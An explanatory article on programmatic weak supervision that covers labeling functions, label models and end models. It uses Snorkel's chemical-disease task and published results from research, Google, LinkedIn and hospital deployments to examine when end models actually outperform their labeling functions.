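# End models that outperform their labeling functions in programmatic weak supervision

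## Labeling functions, label models and end models

Programmatic weak supervision trains a classifier on labels that come from short programs instead of human annotators. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, and it usually learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled one by one. Labeling by hand is expensive, especially when it requires an expert such as a doctor or a chemist, and a project that changes its definition of a class may have to repeat it. Instead, the expert can write rules as short programs, each of which labels some of the examples, often wrongly, and gives no label to the rest. A statistical method merges the rules' outputs into one label per example, and an ordinary classifier trains on the result.

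The classifier is often more accurate than the rules, and it can also give good answers on examples that no rule covers. Both results seem surprising at first, because all of the classifier's training labels came from the rules.

*A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) sets out the field's standard terms. A rule is called a labeling function, the method that merges the rules' outputs is the label model, and the classifier trained on the merged labels is the end model. A labeling function abstains when it gives an example no label.

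### Finding sentences that say a chemical causes a disease

In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) explained the method through the task of finding statements in biomedical abstracts that a chemical causes a disease. The chemical and disease names are already marked in the text. Each pair of a chemical and a disease in the same sentence is one example, labeled true or false depending on whether the sentence states that the chemical causes the disease. The training set held 8,272 pairs from 900 documents, about a quarter of them true, and the team wrote 33 labeling functions for the task. In *WRENCH*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) included this task and its 33 functions in a benchmark of 22 datasets for comparing methods.

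Here are three of the functions that the Snorkel paper describes, in simplified Python:

```python
def lf_causes(x):
    if "causes" in x.words_between_the_names:
        return x.chemical_comes_first      # True or False
    return None                            # abstain

def lf_ctd_causes(x):
    return True if (x.chemical, x.disease) in CTD["Causes"] else None

def lf_ctd_treats(x):
    return False if (x.chemical, x.disease) in CTD["Treats"] else None
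```

The first function checks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns true if the chemical comes first, false if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing. The other two look the pair up in the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), which records known relations between chemicals and diseases, and do not use the wording of the sentence. In general, a labeling function is a function λ that maps an example to a label or to the abstention symbol ∅. It can be as simple as a keyword search or as complicated as another trained model.

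Running every function on every example gives the label matrix, a grid of votes with one row per example and one column per function. The sentences in the small matrix below are made up, with letters standing for the names, except for the fifth, which comes from the real data. A dash marks an abstention.

| | Sentence | `lf_causes` | `lf_ctd_causes` | `lf_ctd_treats` | Majority vote | Weak label (probability of true) | Clean label |
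|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A causes B in some patients. | true | true | – | true | 0.92 | true |
| 2 | D relieved C in most patients. | – | – | false | false | 0.10 | false |
| 3 | E causes F to recede. | true | – | false | tie | 0.25 | false |
| 4 | None of the patients taking G developed H. | – | true | – | true | 0.80 | false |
| 5 | Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration. | – | – | – | none | none | true |

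The clean label in the last column is the one a careful reader would give, and the pipeline never uses it for training. Two votes in the table are wrong. Sentence 3 contains the word "causes", but the chemical makes the disease recede. For sentence 4, the database lists G as a cause of H, which may well be true in general, but in this sentence nobody fell ill.

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) defines three statistics that describe such a matrix, each computed over the whole dataset. Coverage is the share of examples with at least one label, overlap is the share with more than one, and conflict is the share with labels that contradict each other. The toy matrix has coverage of 80%, overlap of 40% and conflict of 20%. Real matrices can be much emptier. In the 2016 experiments, 40 functions for a news task covered 29.4% of the examples, with overlap of 1.4% and conflict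 of 0.15%. Seven functions for a task on drugs and genes covered 7.7%. Even the 146 functions for a genomics task covered only 53.6%, which left almost half of the examples without a label. A classifier that worked only where the rules work would be of little use on such data.

The label model turns each row of votes into one weak label. The simplest label model is majority vote, which counts every vote equally and cannot decide sentence 3, where one function votes true and one votes false. Other label models estimate how accurate each function is and weight its votes by that estimate. For example, the estimates might be 75% for `lf_causes`, 80% for `lf_ctd_causes` and 90% for `lf_ctd_treats`. If true and false are equally common and the functions err independently, a vote for true from the 75% function multiplies the odds of true by 0.75/0.25 = 3, one from the 80% function multiplies them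 by 4, and a vote for false from the 90% function divides them by 9. Sentence 1 then has odds of 12 to 1, a probability of about 0.92. Sentence 3 has odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25, so the label model correctly favors false, the vote of the more accurate function.

The label model estimates each function's accuracy without clean labels, using the pattern of agreements and disagreements among the functions. Roughly, a function that often agrees with the others gets a high estimate. The quality of these estimates depends on whether the model's assumptions about how the functions' errors are related are correct.

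The end model trains last, on the covered sentences and their weak labels. Its input is the sentence alone, without the votes, so after training it needs neither the labeling functions nor the database. For this task, Ratner and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. The two-stage pipeline fits the label model first and then trains the end model on its output. Some later methods train both at once.

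### The noise-aware loss

Training a classifier means adjusting it to make a loss small, the loss being a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. With clean labels each example has one label to fit. A weak label is a probability, and the 2016 paper handled this by taking the expected loss under that probability, which it called the noise-aware loss. If the weak label gives probability p to true, the loss on the example x is

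p · ℓ(h(x), true) + (1 − p) · ℓ(h(x), false),

where h(x) is the end model's prediction and ℓ is the ordinary loss for a known label. The total is the sum or average over the training examples.

Sentence 4 has p = 0.8. Suppose ℓ is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the end model predicts true with probability q, its loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, falls to its minimum of 0.50 at q = 0.8, and rises to 0.93 at q = 0.99. Training on the soft label therefore pushes q toward the label model's probability of 0.8, whereas a hard label of true would push it toward 1.

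Keeping the probabilities matters because the sources differ so much in quality. The Snorkel paper gives an example with one accurate source that labels few points and one poor source that labels many. If the training set uses the accurate source's label where there is one and the poor source's label elsewhere, only 60.3% of its labels are correct, barely better than the poor source alone. Training on these hard labels gives every label equal weight, while training on probabilities gives confident labels more influence on the end model.

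When a weak label is wrong, the training objective, applied to that sentence alone, pushes the end model toward the wrong answer. In sentence 4, the correct answer is false, but an end model that gets it right, say with q = 0.1, has a loss of 1.86, nearly four times the minimum.

### Where the method came from

Labeling by database lookup is older than the rest of the pipeline. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) matched Wikipedia against 1.8 million facts of 102 kinds from Freebase, a large public database. They assumed that if the database links two names, any sentence containing both might express the link, but often it does not. Freebase records that France contains Nantes, so the method also treats a sentence about the Edict of Nantes and the Protestants of France as evidence for a relation between places. Mintz and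 colleagues accepted such errors and had their classifier combine cues from many sentences, so that a single misleading one would count for little. They credited earlier work in bioinformatics with a similar use of weakly labeled data.

The label model grew out of statistical work on human error. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied patient records, which can contain errors and for which the true answer may be unavailable. Their method estimates individual observers' error rates without the true answers. It guesses the answers from the current error rates, then recomputes the error rates from those guesses, and repeats until the estimates converge. Crowdsourcing researchers later applied the method to large numbers of anonymous online workers, and it extends easily to programs that label data. One task in the Snorkel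 paper treats 102 crowd workers as 102 labeling functions.

Data programming, introduced in 2016, joined the two lines of work. Developers of the systems in that paper had previously put their rules in a fixed order and used the first label that any rule returned. Getting the order right could take weeks. Ratner and colleagues instead let all the rules vote, estimated their accuracies from the votes, and passed the resulting probabilities to the end model through the noise-aware loss. They also noted that in data programming a few functions each label a large part of the data, whereas in crowdsourcing many workers each label a few items.

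Snorkel, which a Stanford group presented in 2017, turned this approach into a working system. It offered templates for common kinds of labeling function and kept the end model separate, so users could plug in any classifier with a standard loss. The designers expected that openly available models would keep getting better and that users would want to swap them in.

The expectation that end models would outperform their labeling functions has held up well, though labeling functions have changed at least as much as end models. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write keyword rules from a task description, and adds small classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Average coverage across eleven text datasets reached 98.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement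 is in the accuracy of the labels. *SALUS* (2026) applies labeling functions to the output of several AI agents to find wrong reference answers in benchmarks for translating questions into database queries. *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025) uses models that process images and text together as labeling functions, and its end model was more accurate than the label model and every labeling function.

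### Why an end model might only copy the rules

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a powerful enough classifier ought to reproduce the weak labels exactly on the covered examples and be useless on the others. They illustrate this with two rules for judging whether a text is favorable, one that labels it positive if it contains "incredible" and one that labels it negative if it contains "horrible". An end model that adds up one weight per word can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. This model fits the weak labels perfectly, so it repeats every mistake the rules make. It gives any text with neither word a score of zero, which favors neither label.

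An end model for the chemical task could do the same. It could learn only to look for "causes" between the names and to memorize which pairs of names came with which database votes. It would then give sentence 4 a probability of 0.8, as the label model did, and have no basis for classifying sentence 5.

Sentence 5 is Example 2.5 in the Snorkel paper. None of the 33 labeling functions voted on its pair, magnesium and myasthenia gravis, but a deep neural network trained on Snorkel's weak labels correctly classified the pair as true. Ratner and colleagues' intuition is that, with more unlabeled text, the end model encounters more features that occur together with the ones the rules look for. For example, if phrases like "after magnesium administration" appear in many sentences that some rule labeled true for a different reason, the network could learn to treat such phrases as a sign of causation,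 even in sentences where no rule votes.

The example rules out an end model that merely copies its labeling functions, but it is a single sentence chosen by the system's designers and doesn't show how often the same thing happens. The experiment also made abstentions more likely than in normal use. To test whether the system could discover unfamiliar relations, the team deleted a random half of the CTD's relations and evaluated only on pairs missing from the remaining half, so the database functions had nothing to match.

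Lang and colleagues name two ways an end model can do better than copying its labeling functions. Coverage expansion means predicting well on examples that received no weak label, such as the magnesium sentence. Pseudolabel correction means making fewer errors than the weak labels on the examples that received one. Answering false on sentence 4 would be one such correction. Pseudolabel correction is harder to reconcile with the training objective, because each correction increases the end model's training loss. We can't tell from a low training loss alone whether an end model has learned the task or only the rules, since the word-weight model fits its training labels perfectly but achieves neither kind of gain.

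## How to measure whether an end model beats its labeling functions

To measure whether an end model beats its labeling functions, researchers need a test set of cleanly labeled examples that were not used in training. The end model is easy to score because it labels every example. The labeling functions contradict each other and abstain, often on most of the data, so researchers must first decide how to turn their votes into a score. Depending on that decision, the same end model can look 4 points worse than its labeling functions or 44 points better.

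### What to compare the end model with

The most literal comparison is with the best single labeling function, but it is awkward because a function can be very accurate on very few examples. Zhang and colleagues' WRENCH benchmark includes a spam task with 73 functions for text messages. The average function votes on 0.72% of the messages and is right on about 97% of those. An end model has little room to beat such a function on the messages it votes on, but will almost certainly do at least as well on the full set, because the function abstains on nearly all of it. Finding the best function also requires clean labels, which the pipeline is meant to do without.

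Majority vote uses all of the functions and needs no fitting, yet it is a strong baseline. In *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a benchmark of text classification tasks, majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method did best among the label models tested. Zhang and colleagues recommend trying majority vote and MeTaL, a later label model from the group behind Snorkel, based on averages over 14 classification datasets. In *Classifying Unstructured Clinical Notes via Automatic Weak Supervision* (2022), majority vote and data programming each did better on two of four datasets. The widest gap was on Amazon reviews, where majority vote labeled 65.2% correctly and data programming 58.0%. An end model that beats a more elaborate label model may therefore still do worse than majority vote.

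The most informative baseline is the label model that supplied the end model's own training labels, applied directly to the test examples. Any difference then comes from training the end model, since the functions and the method of combining them are the same. Zhang and colleagues score label models this way, and the difference can go in either direction. On eight datasets where the task is to find names and similar phrases in text, majority vote averages an F1 score of 64.38. BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, reaches 65.62 after training on the majority-vote labels. An LSTM trained from scratch on the same labels reaches only 62.47, so here the end model is worse than the votes. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true positives that it finds.)

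Published comparisons don't always test methods under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues cite COSINE, a method for training end models, as an example. Its developers paired it with majority vote and compared the result with MeTaL's output, without training an end model on MeTaL's labels. COSINE's measured advantage therefore includes any gain that an ordinary end model would have brought. The paper on clinical notes reports the accuracy of the label models on the training set and all other results on the test set, so the figures describe different examples.

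### What an abstention counts as

In an invented test set of 1,000 examples, the labeling functions cover 400 and abstain on the other 600. For simplicity, each part is half positive and half negative, and errors are equally common in both classes. The weak labels are right on 80% of the 400. The end model is right on 85% of the 400 and 70% of the 600, or 76% overall. The table compares the weak labels with the end model under different treatments of the 600 abstentions.

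| Treatment of the 600 uncovered examples | Weak labels | End model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out for both | 80% | 85% | +5 |
| Leave them out for the weak labels only | 80% | 76% | −4 |
| Count abstentions as coin flips | 62% | 76% | +14 |
| Count abstentions as wrong | 32% | 76% | +44 |
| Count abstentions as negative, report accuracy | 62% | 76% | +14 |
| Count abstentions as negative, report F1 | 45.7 | 76.0 | +30.3 |

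Excluding uncovered examples only when scoring the weak labels is a mistake, because it compares accuracy on an easy subset with accuracy on the whole set. The other treatments measure different things. Counting abstentions as wrong makes sense if an unanswered case is as bad as a wrong answer, but it's a poor measure of what the end model has learned. Under that rule, an end model that copied the weak labels and guessed at random on the other 600 examples would appear to gain 30 points. Lang and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier theoretical bound, which counts every uncovered example as an end-model error even though random guessing would get half of them right.

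When no labeling function votes on an example, guessing at random is reasonable if the classes are balanced. If positives are rare, it makes more sense to count the abstention as a negative. In one of Snorkel's tasks, only 4.1% of the pairs are true, so answering "false" whenever no function votes would usually be right. Researchers report F1 instead of accuracy for such tasks, because a model that answers "false" for every pair would still be about 96% accurate. Under F1, a true pair with no votes counts as a miss, and a false pair with no votes doesn't affect the score.

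In the invented example, this treatment gives the weak labels 80% precision and only 32% recall, while the end model has 76% for both. The end model's higher recall raises F1 by 30 points, although the same answers raise accuracy by 14 points.

When the task is to find names in text, the choice comes up even earlier, during the vote. A function that looks for company names finds nothing at most words, and this can be counted as either an abstention or a vote for "not a name". Zhang and colleagues tried both on CoNLL-03, a collection of news articles with 16 labeling functions. When they counted it as a vote, the functions that had found nothing outvoted the ones that had found something. Recall dropped to about 4%, and the F1 of majority vote fell from 60.36 to 8.10, a baseline so low that almost any end model would look impressive against it.

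Even a sensible baseline can score low mainly because the labeling functions abstain. On the spam task, the functions are right about 97% of the time when they vote, but together they cover only about 40% of the training messages. The data programming label model has an F1 of 23.78, while the best end model reaches 98.02. Most of this 74-point gap probably comes from messages on which no function voted, and little of it from correcting wrong votes.

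### Separating correction from expansion

Pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion need different baselines because they concern different examples. For correction, the baseline is the weak labels' error rate on the covered examples. Expansion concerns examples that have no weak labels, so the baseline is guessing.

Both fit into one formula. Let c be the coverage, a the accuracy of the weak labels on covered examples, and g the credit that an abstention receives, such as 0.5 for a coin flip. If the end model's accuracy is s on covered examples and t on uncovered ones, its total gain in accuracy is

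c · (s − a) + (1 − c) · (t − g).

The first term is the contribution from pseudolabel correction, and the second is the contribution from coverage expansion. In the invented example, correction contributes 0.4 × (85 − 80) = 2 points. If abstentions are scored as coin flips, expansion contributes 0.6 × (70 − 50) = 12 points. If they count as wrong, g is zero and expansion contributes 42 points, while correction still contributes 2. How abstentions are scored affects only the expansion term, which is the larger one here under either rule.

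Correction is also a net figure. The weak labels are wrong on 80 of the 400 covered examples and the end model on 60. The end model may have fixed 20 errors and introduced none, or fixed 50 and introduced 30. A user who wrote a rule for one important kind of case would want to know which happened, and can find out only by comparing the weak labels with the model's predictions example by example.

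Lang and colleagues measured the two gains separately on IMDb movie reviews. The weak labels came from their "incredible" and "horrible" rules. Whichever word appeared more often in a review determined its label, and a tie counted as an abstention. The end model was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns each review into a list of numbers. The table gives error rates, using the worst of five training runs for the end model.

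| | Weak labels, covered reviews | End model, covered reviews | End model, uncovered reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 35% | 29% |

Coverage expansion occurred in both classes, since both error rates on uncovered reviews are well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Pseudolabel correction occurred only for negative reviews. The end model in its worst run made slightly more errors on positive reviews than the two-word rule did. An overall error rate could have hidden this difference. If the two classes were equally common among the covered reviews, the average error would have fallen from 22% to 19.5%, which looks like a modest improvement in both classes.

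### Snorkel's 2017 results

Ratner and colleagues reported results for both the label model and the end model on four tasks that involve finding relations in text. CDR is the chemical and disease task from the previous section. The Chem task is to find the reagents and products of chemical reactions in scientific abstracts, the EHR task is to find pain levels at particular places in the body in clinical notes, and the Spouses task is to find married couples in news articles. All four end models were LSTMs. The team counted a pair as negative when the label model gave it no label.

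| Task | Label model: precision | Recall | F1 | End model: precision | Recall | F1 | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chem | 78.6 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 87.0 | 39.2 | 54.1 | +20.3 |
| EHR | 77.1 | 72.9 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 81.4 | +6.5 |
| CDR | 52.3 | 30.4 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 54.3 | 45.3 | +6.8 |
| Spouses | 53.5 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 48.4 | 61.6 | 54.2 | −3.2 |

The end model won on three of the four tasks, and F1 rose by 7.6 points on average. Ratner and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to recall, which they say increased "by 43.15% on average". That figure is the average of the relative changes in recall, which were +81.5% on Chem, +13.3% on EHR, +78.6% on CDR and −0.8% on Spouses. In percentage points, the changes were +17.6, +9.7, +23.9 and −0.5, an average of 12.7. Ré, one of Snorkel's developers, repeats the claim in the slides *Theory & Systems for Weak Supervision*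 as a 43% boost in recall without mentioning that it's relative, so a reader could easily take it for 43 percentage points.

Chem has the largest gain in F1, but its test set contains few true pairs. Of its 1,232 pairs, 4.1% are true, and the percentages in the table fit one set of whole-number counts. By those counts, the label model found 11 of the 51 true pairs and the end model found 20, with three false alarms each. Finding nine more pairs with no additional false alarms is a real improvement, but each pair changes recall by about two points, so a different sample of abstracts could have given a noticeably different result.

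On CDR the end model found many more true pairs than the label model, but precision fell from 52.3% to 38.8%. For every 1,000 true pairs in the data, the label model finds 304 and raises about 277 false alarms, while the end model finds 543 and raises about 856. Each additional true pair comes with more than two additional false alarms. F1 still rises, and a team that screens abstracts for unknown side effects and checks every hit by hand might also consider this an improvement. For a database that publishes the output unchecked, the label model would be the better choice.

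On Spouses, the end model had lower precision, recall and F1 than the labeling functions' votes. Recall fell by only half a point, or about one couple, since about 220 of the 2,697 test pairs are true spouses. The end model did worse because it produced about 26 more false positives. The weak labels probably didn't limit it, because it reached the same F1 of 54.2 when trained on hand labels.

The Snorkel paper's headline result hides this loss because it uses distant supervision as the baseline. Snorkel beats that baseline by 132% on average, again a mean of relative changes in F1. Distant supervision here means a model trained on labels from a database lookup alone or, for EHR, from existing text patterns. On Spouses its F1 is only 15.4, so the end model beats it by 38.8 points despite scoring 3.2 points below its own label model. This comparison is a fair test of whether writing more labeling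 functions helps, but it can't show whether the end model improves on them.

The table also doesn't separate correction from expansion. An abstention counts as negative, so a true pair lowers the label model's recall equally whether no function voted on it or the functions voted against it. The better evidence for expansion is qualitative. According to Ré, the labeling functions for finding disease-causing chemicals looked for words such as "causes" and "induces", while the end model also gave large weights to phrases like "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of", which no function mentions. These phrases could help the end model on sentences where every function abstains, but they could equally help it overrule a wrong vote.

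Four years later, the results for CDR and Spouses were reversed. In the 2021 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a label model alone had the best result on CDR, with an F1 of 69.61 against 61.40 for the best end model. On Spouses, an end model won by 56.52 to 46.62. The tasks have the same names as the 2017 ones but differ in important ways. In 2017, Ratner and colleagues tested CDR only on pairs that the database functions could not match, which put the labeling functions' votes at a disadvantage. On Spouses, they used an LSTM and eleven labeling functions, while the winning end model in 2021 was a pretrained language model with additional self-training that learned from nine.

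## Reported gains in research, medicine and industry

Most published deployments of weak supervision compare the end model with another trained model, not with the labeling functions' votes. This comparison can show that the weak labels were good enough to train on, but not that the end model improved on them. When teams also scored the votes, the end model usually scored higher, by a fraction of a point of F1 to about 25 points.

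### The first data programming experiments

In 2016, Ratner and colleagues tested data programming on three tasks of finding relations in text: relations between real-world entities in news articles, statements that a genetic mutation causes a trait, and interactions between genes. The tasks had 7 to 146 labeling functions, which covered only 7.7% to 53.6% of the examples.

Each task's baseline was a model trained on labels from the same rules in their old, hand-set order. Ratner and colleagues made the comparison twice for each task, once with hand-tuned features and once with an LSTM. F1 rose in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.9 points. They report an average gain of 2.34 points, although the six differences in their table average 2.61.

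On the news task, the labeling functions contradicted each other on about one covered example in 200, so the ordered rules and the label model must have produced the same label for almost all the others. Yet F1 rose by 1.9 points with hand-tuned features and by 3.1 with the LSTM. Most of that gain presumably came from the labels' probabilities, which let the end model rely more on the better rules.

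Each comparison was between trained end models, and the team never scored the labeling functions' votes themselves. The paper's other results have the same limit. On the news task, the LSTM scored 5.98 points higher than a published LSTM trained on hand-labeled data. In a hackathon, a handful of bioinformatics researchers built a disease tagger with 12 labeling functions in under eight hours and came within 10 points of a supervised model. These are good results for labels that took so little work, but an end model that only copied the labeling functions' votes on the examples they covered might have achieved them. Ratner and colleagues first reported the votes' scores a year later, with Snorkel, when the end model outscored the votes on three of four tasks.

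### Google and LinkedIn

*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) adapted Snorkel for use at Google and tested it on three tasks, two of which involved classifying content. For the first, a developer wrote ten labeling functions to detect a topic of interest. For the second, a developer wrote eight to detect references to a category of products. Google had just widened that category to include accessories and parts, which made the old negative labels unusable.

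Some of the functions simply checked keywords or the linked web address. Others drew on resources that Google already had. One used a topic model that was too coarse to identify the right content but could rule out obviously unrelated content. Another looked up translations of the keywords in ten languages. The end models were logistic regressions, which are among the simplest classifiers. They were trained on 684,000 examples for the topic and 6.5 million for the products.

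Google kept the absolute scores private. The table gives each score as a percentage of the score from the same kind of classifier trained on a hand-labeled development set, which had about 11,000 examples for the topic task and 14,000 for the product task.

| Task | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Label model | 84.4% | 101.7% | 93.9% |
| Topic | End model | 100.6% | 132.1% | 117.5% |
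| Products | Label model | 103.8% | 102.0% | 102.7% |
| Products | End model | 99.2% | 110.1% | 105.2% |

Compared directly with the label model's combined votes, the end model's F1 was 25% higher on the topic task and 2.4% higher on the product task. Positives were rare, with only about 95 in the topic test set and about 190 in the product test set, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

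The end model outperformed the labeling functions with less information than they had. Several functions relied on internal models that required too much computation to run on all content, or on web crawls that took too long. Bach and colleagues call such resources non-servable, meaning that a live product can't use them. The end model used only servable features, which take little time and computation to produce. During training, a non-servable model might mark a page as relevant, and the end model can then learn which servable features tend to appear on such pages. Once trained, the end model no longer needs the non-servable one.

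To measure how much this transfer contributed, the team removed every labeling function that depended on a non-servable resource, which left only pattern-based rules. The end model's F1 fell from 117.5% to 86.1% of the baseline on the topic task, and from 105.2% to 62.5% on the product task. Almost all of the loss was in precision. For Google, the transfer arguably mattered more than the gain in accuracy. The label model couldn't have run in the live product, so an end model that only matched it would still have been useful.

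The third task was to detect certain events on two of Google's platforms as they happened. It had 140 sources of labels, including older models, graphs of relationships and existing heuristics, but none could run on the information available at the moment of an event. Bach and colleagues trained a neural network on the combined labels and compared it with the same network trained on a cruder combination, which marked an event as positive if any source did. With the better labels, the network identified 58% more events of interest, and quality rose by 4.5% on an internal measure. The paper gives no score for the sources' votes on this task, though the team could have scored them on past events.

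*Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (Vasudevan, 2025) describes a more recent deployment at LinkedIn, which used ten labeling functions to reduce the number of irrelevant results in job search. One checks whether a job title in the query also appears in the job's title, and another whether the job is more than one level of seniority away from the user. The deployment departs further from the standard pipeline because the label model sets its weights from 4,500 search results that annotators labeled by hand, instead of from agreements among the functions.

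The end model is a neural network with tens of millions of parameters that ranks jobs. It already had training labels from user activity, with a high value for applying to a job and a low one for dismissing it. Vasudevan used the label model to correct them. If p is the probability that a job is irrelevant, the old label y becomes

(1 − p) · y + p · y₀,

where y₀ is the value for an irrelevant job. If an application counts as 1 and an irrelevant job as 0, an application to a job with p = 0.7 counts as only 0.3.

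Vasudevan compared the new ranker with the old one. A standard score for how well the top ten results are ordered rose by 34–42% when judged against the weak labels but fell by 1–2% when judged against user activity. The increase shows that the ranker learned the weak labels, but not that it outperformed them, since a perfect copy of the labels would have scored even higher. The live results are better evidence because they aren't judged against the weak labels. Positive ratings from recruiters rose by 11%, and the number of job sessions by 0.8%. But these gains don't separate the end model's contribution from that of the labeling functions, some of which also run in the live system and supply their votes to the ranker as inputs.

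Unusually, the paper also describes versions that did not meet the company's goals. The first improved relevance but reduced revenue. The second, which set y₀ to zero, improved relevance further, but users applied for fewer jobs and dismissed more. The successful version left the labels of advertised jobs unchanged. Improving label quality can therefore harm other business goals.

### Hospital records and genetics

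Medical projects have made the most detailed comparisons between end models and the votes of their labeling functions. Callahan, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records*, used two classifiers to search the notes of 6,583 patients with hip replacements. One identified sentences that reported a current complication of an implant, and the other identified sentences that reported current pain at a particular place in the body. The team wrote 50 labeling functions, some shared by both tasks. One function votes false on anything in the "Past Medical History" section, because text there probably describes an old problem. The end models were LSTMs, and the baseline was a majority vote of the functions on the same test notes.

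| Task | Majority vote: precision | Recall | F1 | End model: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 81.4 | 64.8 | 72.1 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Implant complications | 81.6 | 31.7 | 45.6 | 82.6 | 61.1 | 70.2 |

In one of the clearest gains in the literature, the end model, an LSTM, found nearly twice as many complications as the labeling functions' votes without losing precision. For complications, it beat the rules at every decision threshold only when it was trained on more than 10,000 weakly labeled documents. The rules scored 12.6% higher on one type of complication, abnormalities on X-rays and other scans.

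The additional recall changed the comparison of implant systems. Among 2,704 patients with a single implant, billing codes recorded a repeat operation for only 78, and the codes alone showed no significant difference between systems. The notes yielded another 504 such events, and with these included, some systems had significantly higher or lower risks than others. Callahan and colleagues describe the medical findings as exploratory, and some of the extracted events are probably false.

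The LSTM was trained on the label model's probabilities but compared with majority vote, so its lead overstates the end model's contribution by including whatever the label model added. Fries, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked on the earlier project, measured the two contributions separately in *Ontology-driven weak supervision for clinical entity classification in electronic health records*. They turned medical dictionaries into labeling functions and added rules written for each task. Their system, Trove, uses BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical text, as the end model. The table gives F1 scores and the numbers of dictionary functions and added rules for each task.

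| Task | Functions | Majority vote | Label model | BioBERT on weak labels | BioBERT on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 22 + 9 | 81.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| Diseases | 16 + 6 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 84.5 |
| Disorders | 25 + 11 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 |
| Drugs | 16 + 11 | 82.2 | 85.8 | 88.3 | 93.2 |
| Negation | 0 + 17 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 96.1 |
| Timing of events | 0 + 27 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 72.9 | 86.2 |

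BioBERT scored an average of 5.0 points higher than majority vote, with 3.5 points coming from the label model and only 1.5 from BioBERT itself. When only the dictionaries were used, on the first four tasks, the label model added 4.1 points and BioBERT just 0.3. Fries and colleagues conclude that the label model may be enough by itself in many settings, since it takes far fewer resources to train.

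Trove was also deployed in Stanford's emergency department from March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find disorders in the notes. BioBERT did slightly worse than the label model, with an F1 of 72.6 against 73.4, on a test set of only 20 notes. The other task was to find patients who had been exposed to someone with a confirmed infection. On 776 test notes, the label model scored the same as majority vote, and BioBERT raised F1 from 75.2 to 80.4.

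The end models in these two projects gained more where the votes had missed more. The gain was 24.6 points for implant complications, where the votes' recall was 31.7%, 9.2 points for pain (64.8% recall), and 5.2 points for exposure (69.1% recall). For disorders, where the votes' recall was 73.9%, the end model lost 0.8 points. Four comparisons with different baselines can't establish a rule, and Snorkel's 2017 pain task is a partial exception, with a gain of 6.5 points from a recall of 72.9%. But we would expect this pattern if end models gain mainly by finding cases that the functions missed.

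Some successful projects have no end model. Kuleshov, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *A machine-compiled database of genome-wide association studies*, extracted more than 6,000 links between genetic variants and traits from 589 papers. Each classifier had between 4 and 12 labeling functions, and the team used the label model's output directly as the prediction. The system recovered about 81% of the links that human curators had recorded from the same papers, including those where the trait was only approximately right. Two annotators checked 100 links that were missing from the curators' databases and found that 88 met the system's specifications. This is good evidence that combined votes can be accurate enough to use, but it doesn't show whether an end model would have improved on them.

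### Language models as labeling functions

A labeling function can also be a question put to a language model. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) rewrote labeling functions from the WRENCH benchmark as yes-or-no questions. One of the original functions for finding married couples votes "not married" if a word such as "brother" or "aunt" appears between two names. The new version asks the model whether the two people are family members. It votes "not married" if the answer is yes and abstains if the answer is no.

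Prompting a language model catches more than a keyword search but makes more mistakes. One rule for detecting spam comments on YouTube searches for variations of the phrase "check out", with 100% precision and 45% recall. When Smith and colleagues instead prompted a language model to check whether the comment contained those words, it also flagged some comments with a similar meaning. Precision fell to 76% and recall rose to 58%.

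The main experiments used T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters. A label model combined its answers to the different questions, and RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, trained on the combined labels. The table compares this with training RoBERTa on labels from the original rules and, separately, on labels from prompting T0++ directly for the answer, such as whether a comment is spam.

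| Task | Original rules | One direct question | Several questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 94.9 | 58.7 | 92.0 |
| Text-message spam (F1) | 92.4 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Married couples (F1) | 37.9 | 41.5 | 62.9 |

Asking several narrow questions worked much better than asking for the answer directly, but the advantage over hand-written rules is less certain. Smith and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.1 points over the rules, but all of it comes from the married-couples task, and scores on the other two tasks fell slightly. The rules' score of 37.9 on the married-couples task is also a weak baseline. The best end model in WRENCH had already reached 56.5 on that task, so a stronger end model could have closed most of the gap.

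Every number in the table measures a trained RoBERTa, including those for the single direct question. Smith and colleagues write that the smaller models often improve on the language model alone, but these results compare sets of training labels, so they don't show whether RoBERTa outperformed the answers it learned from.

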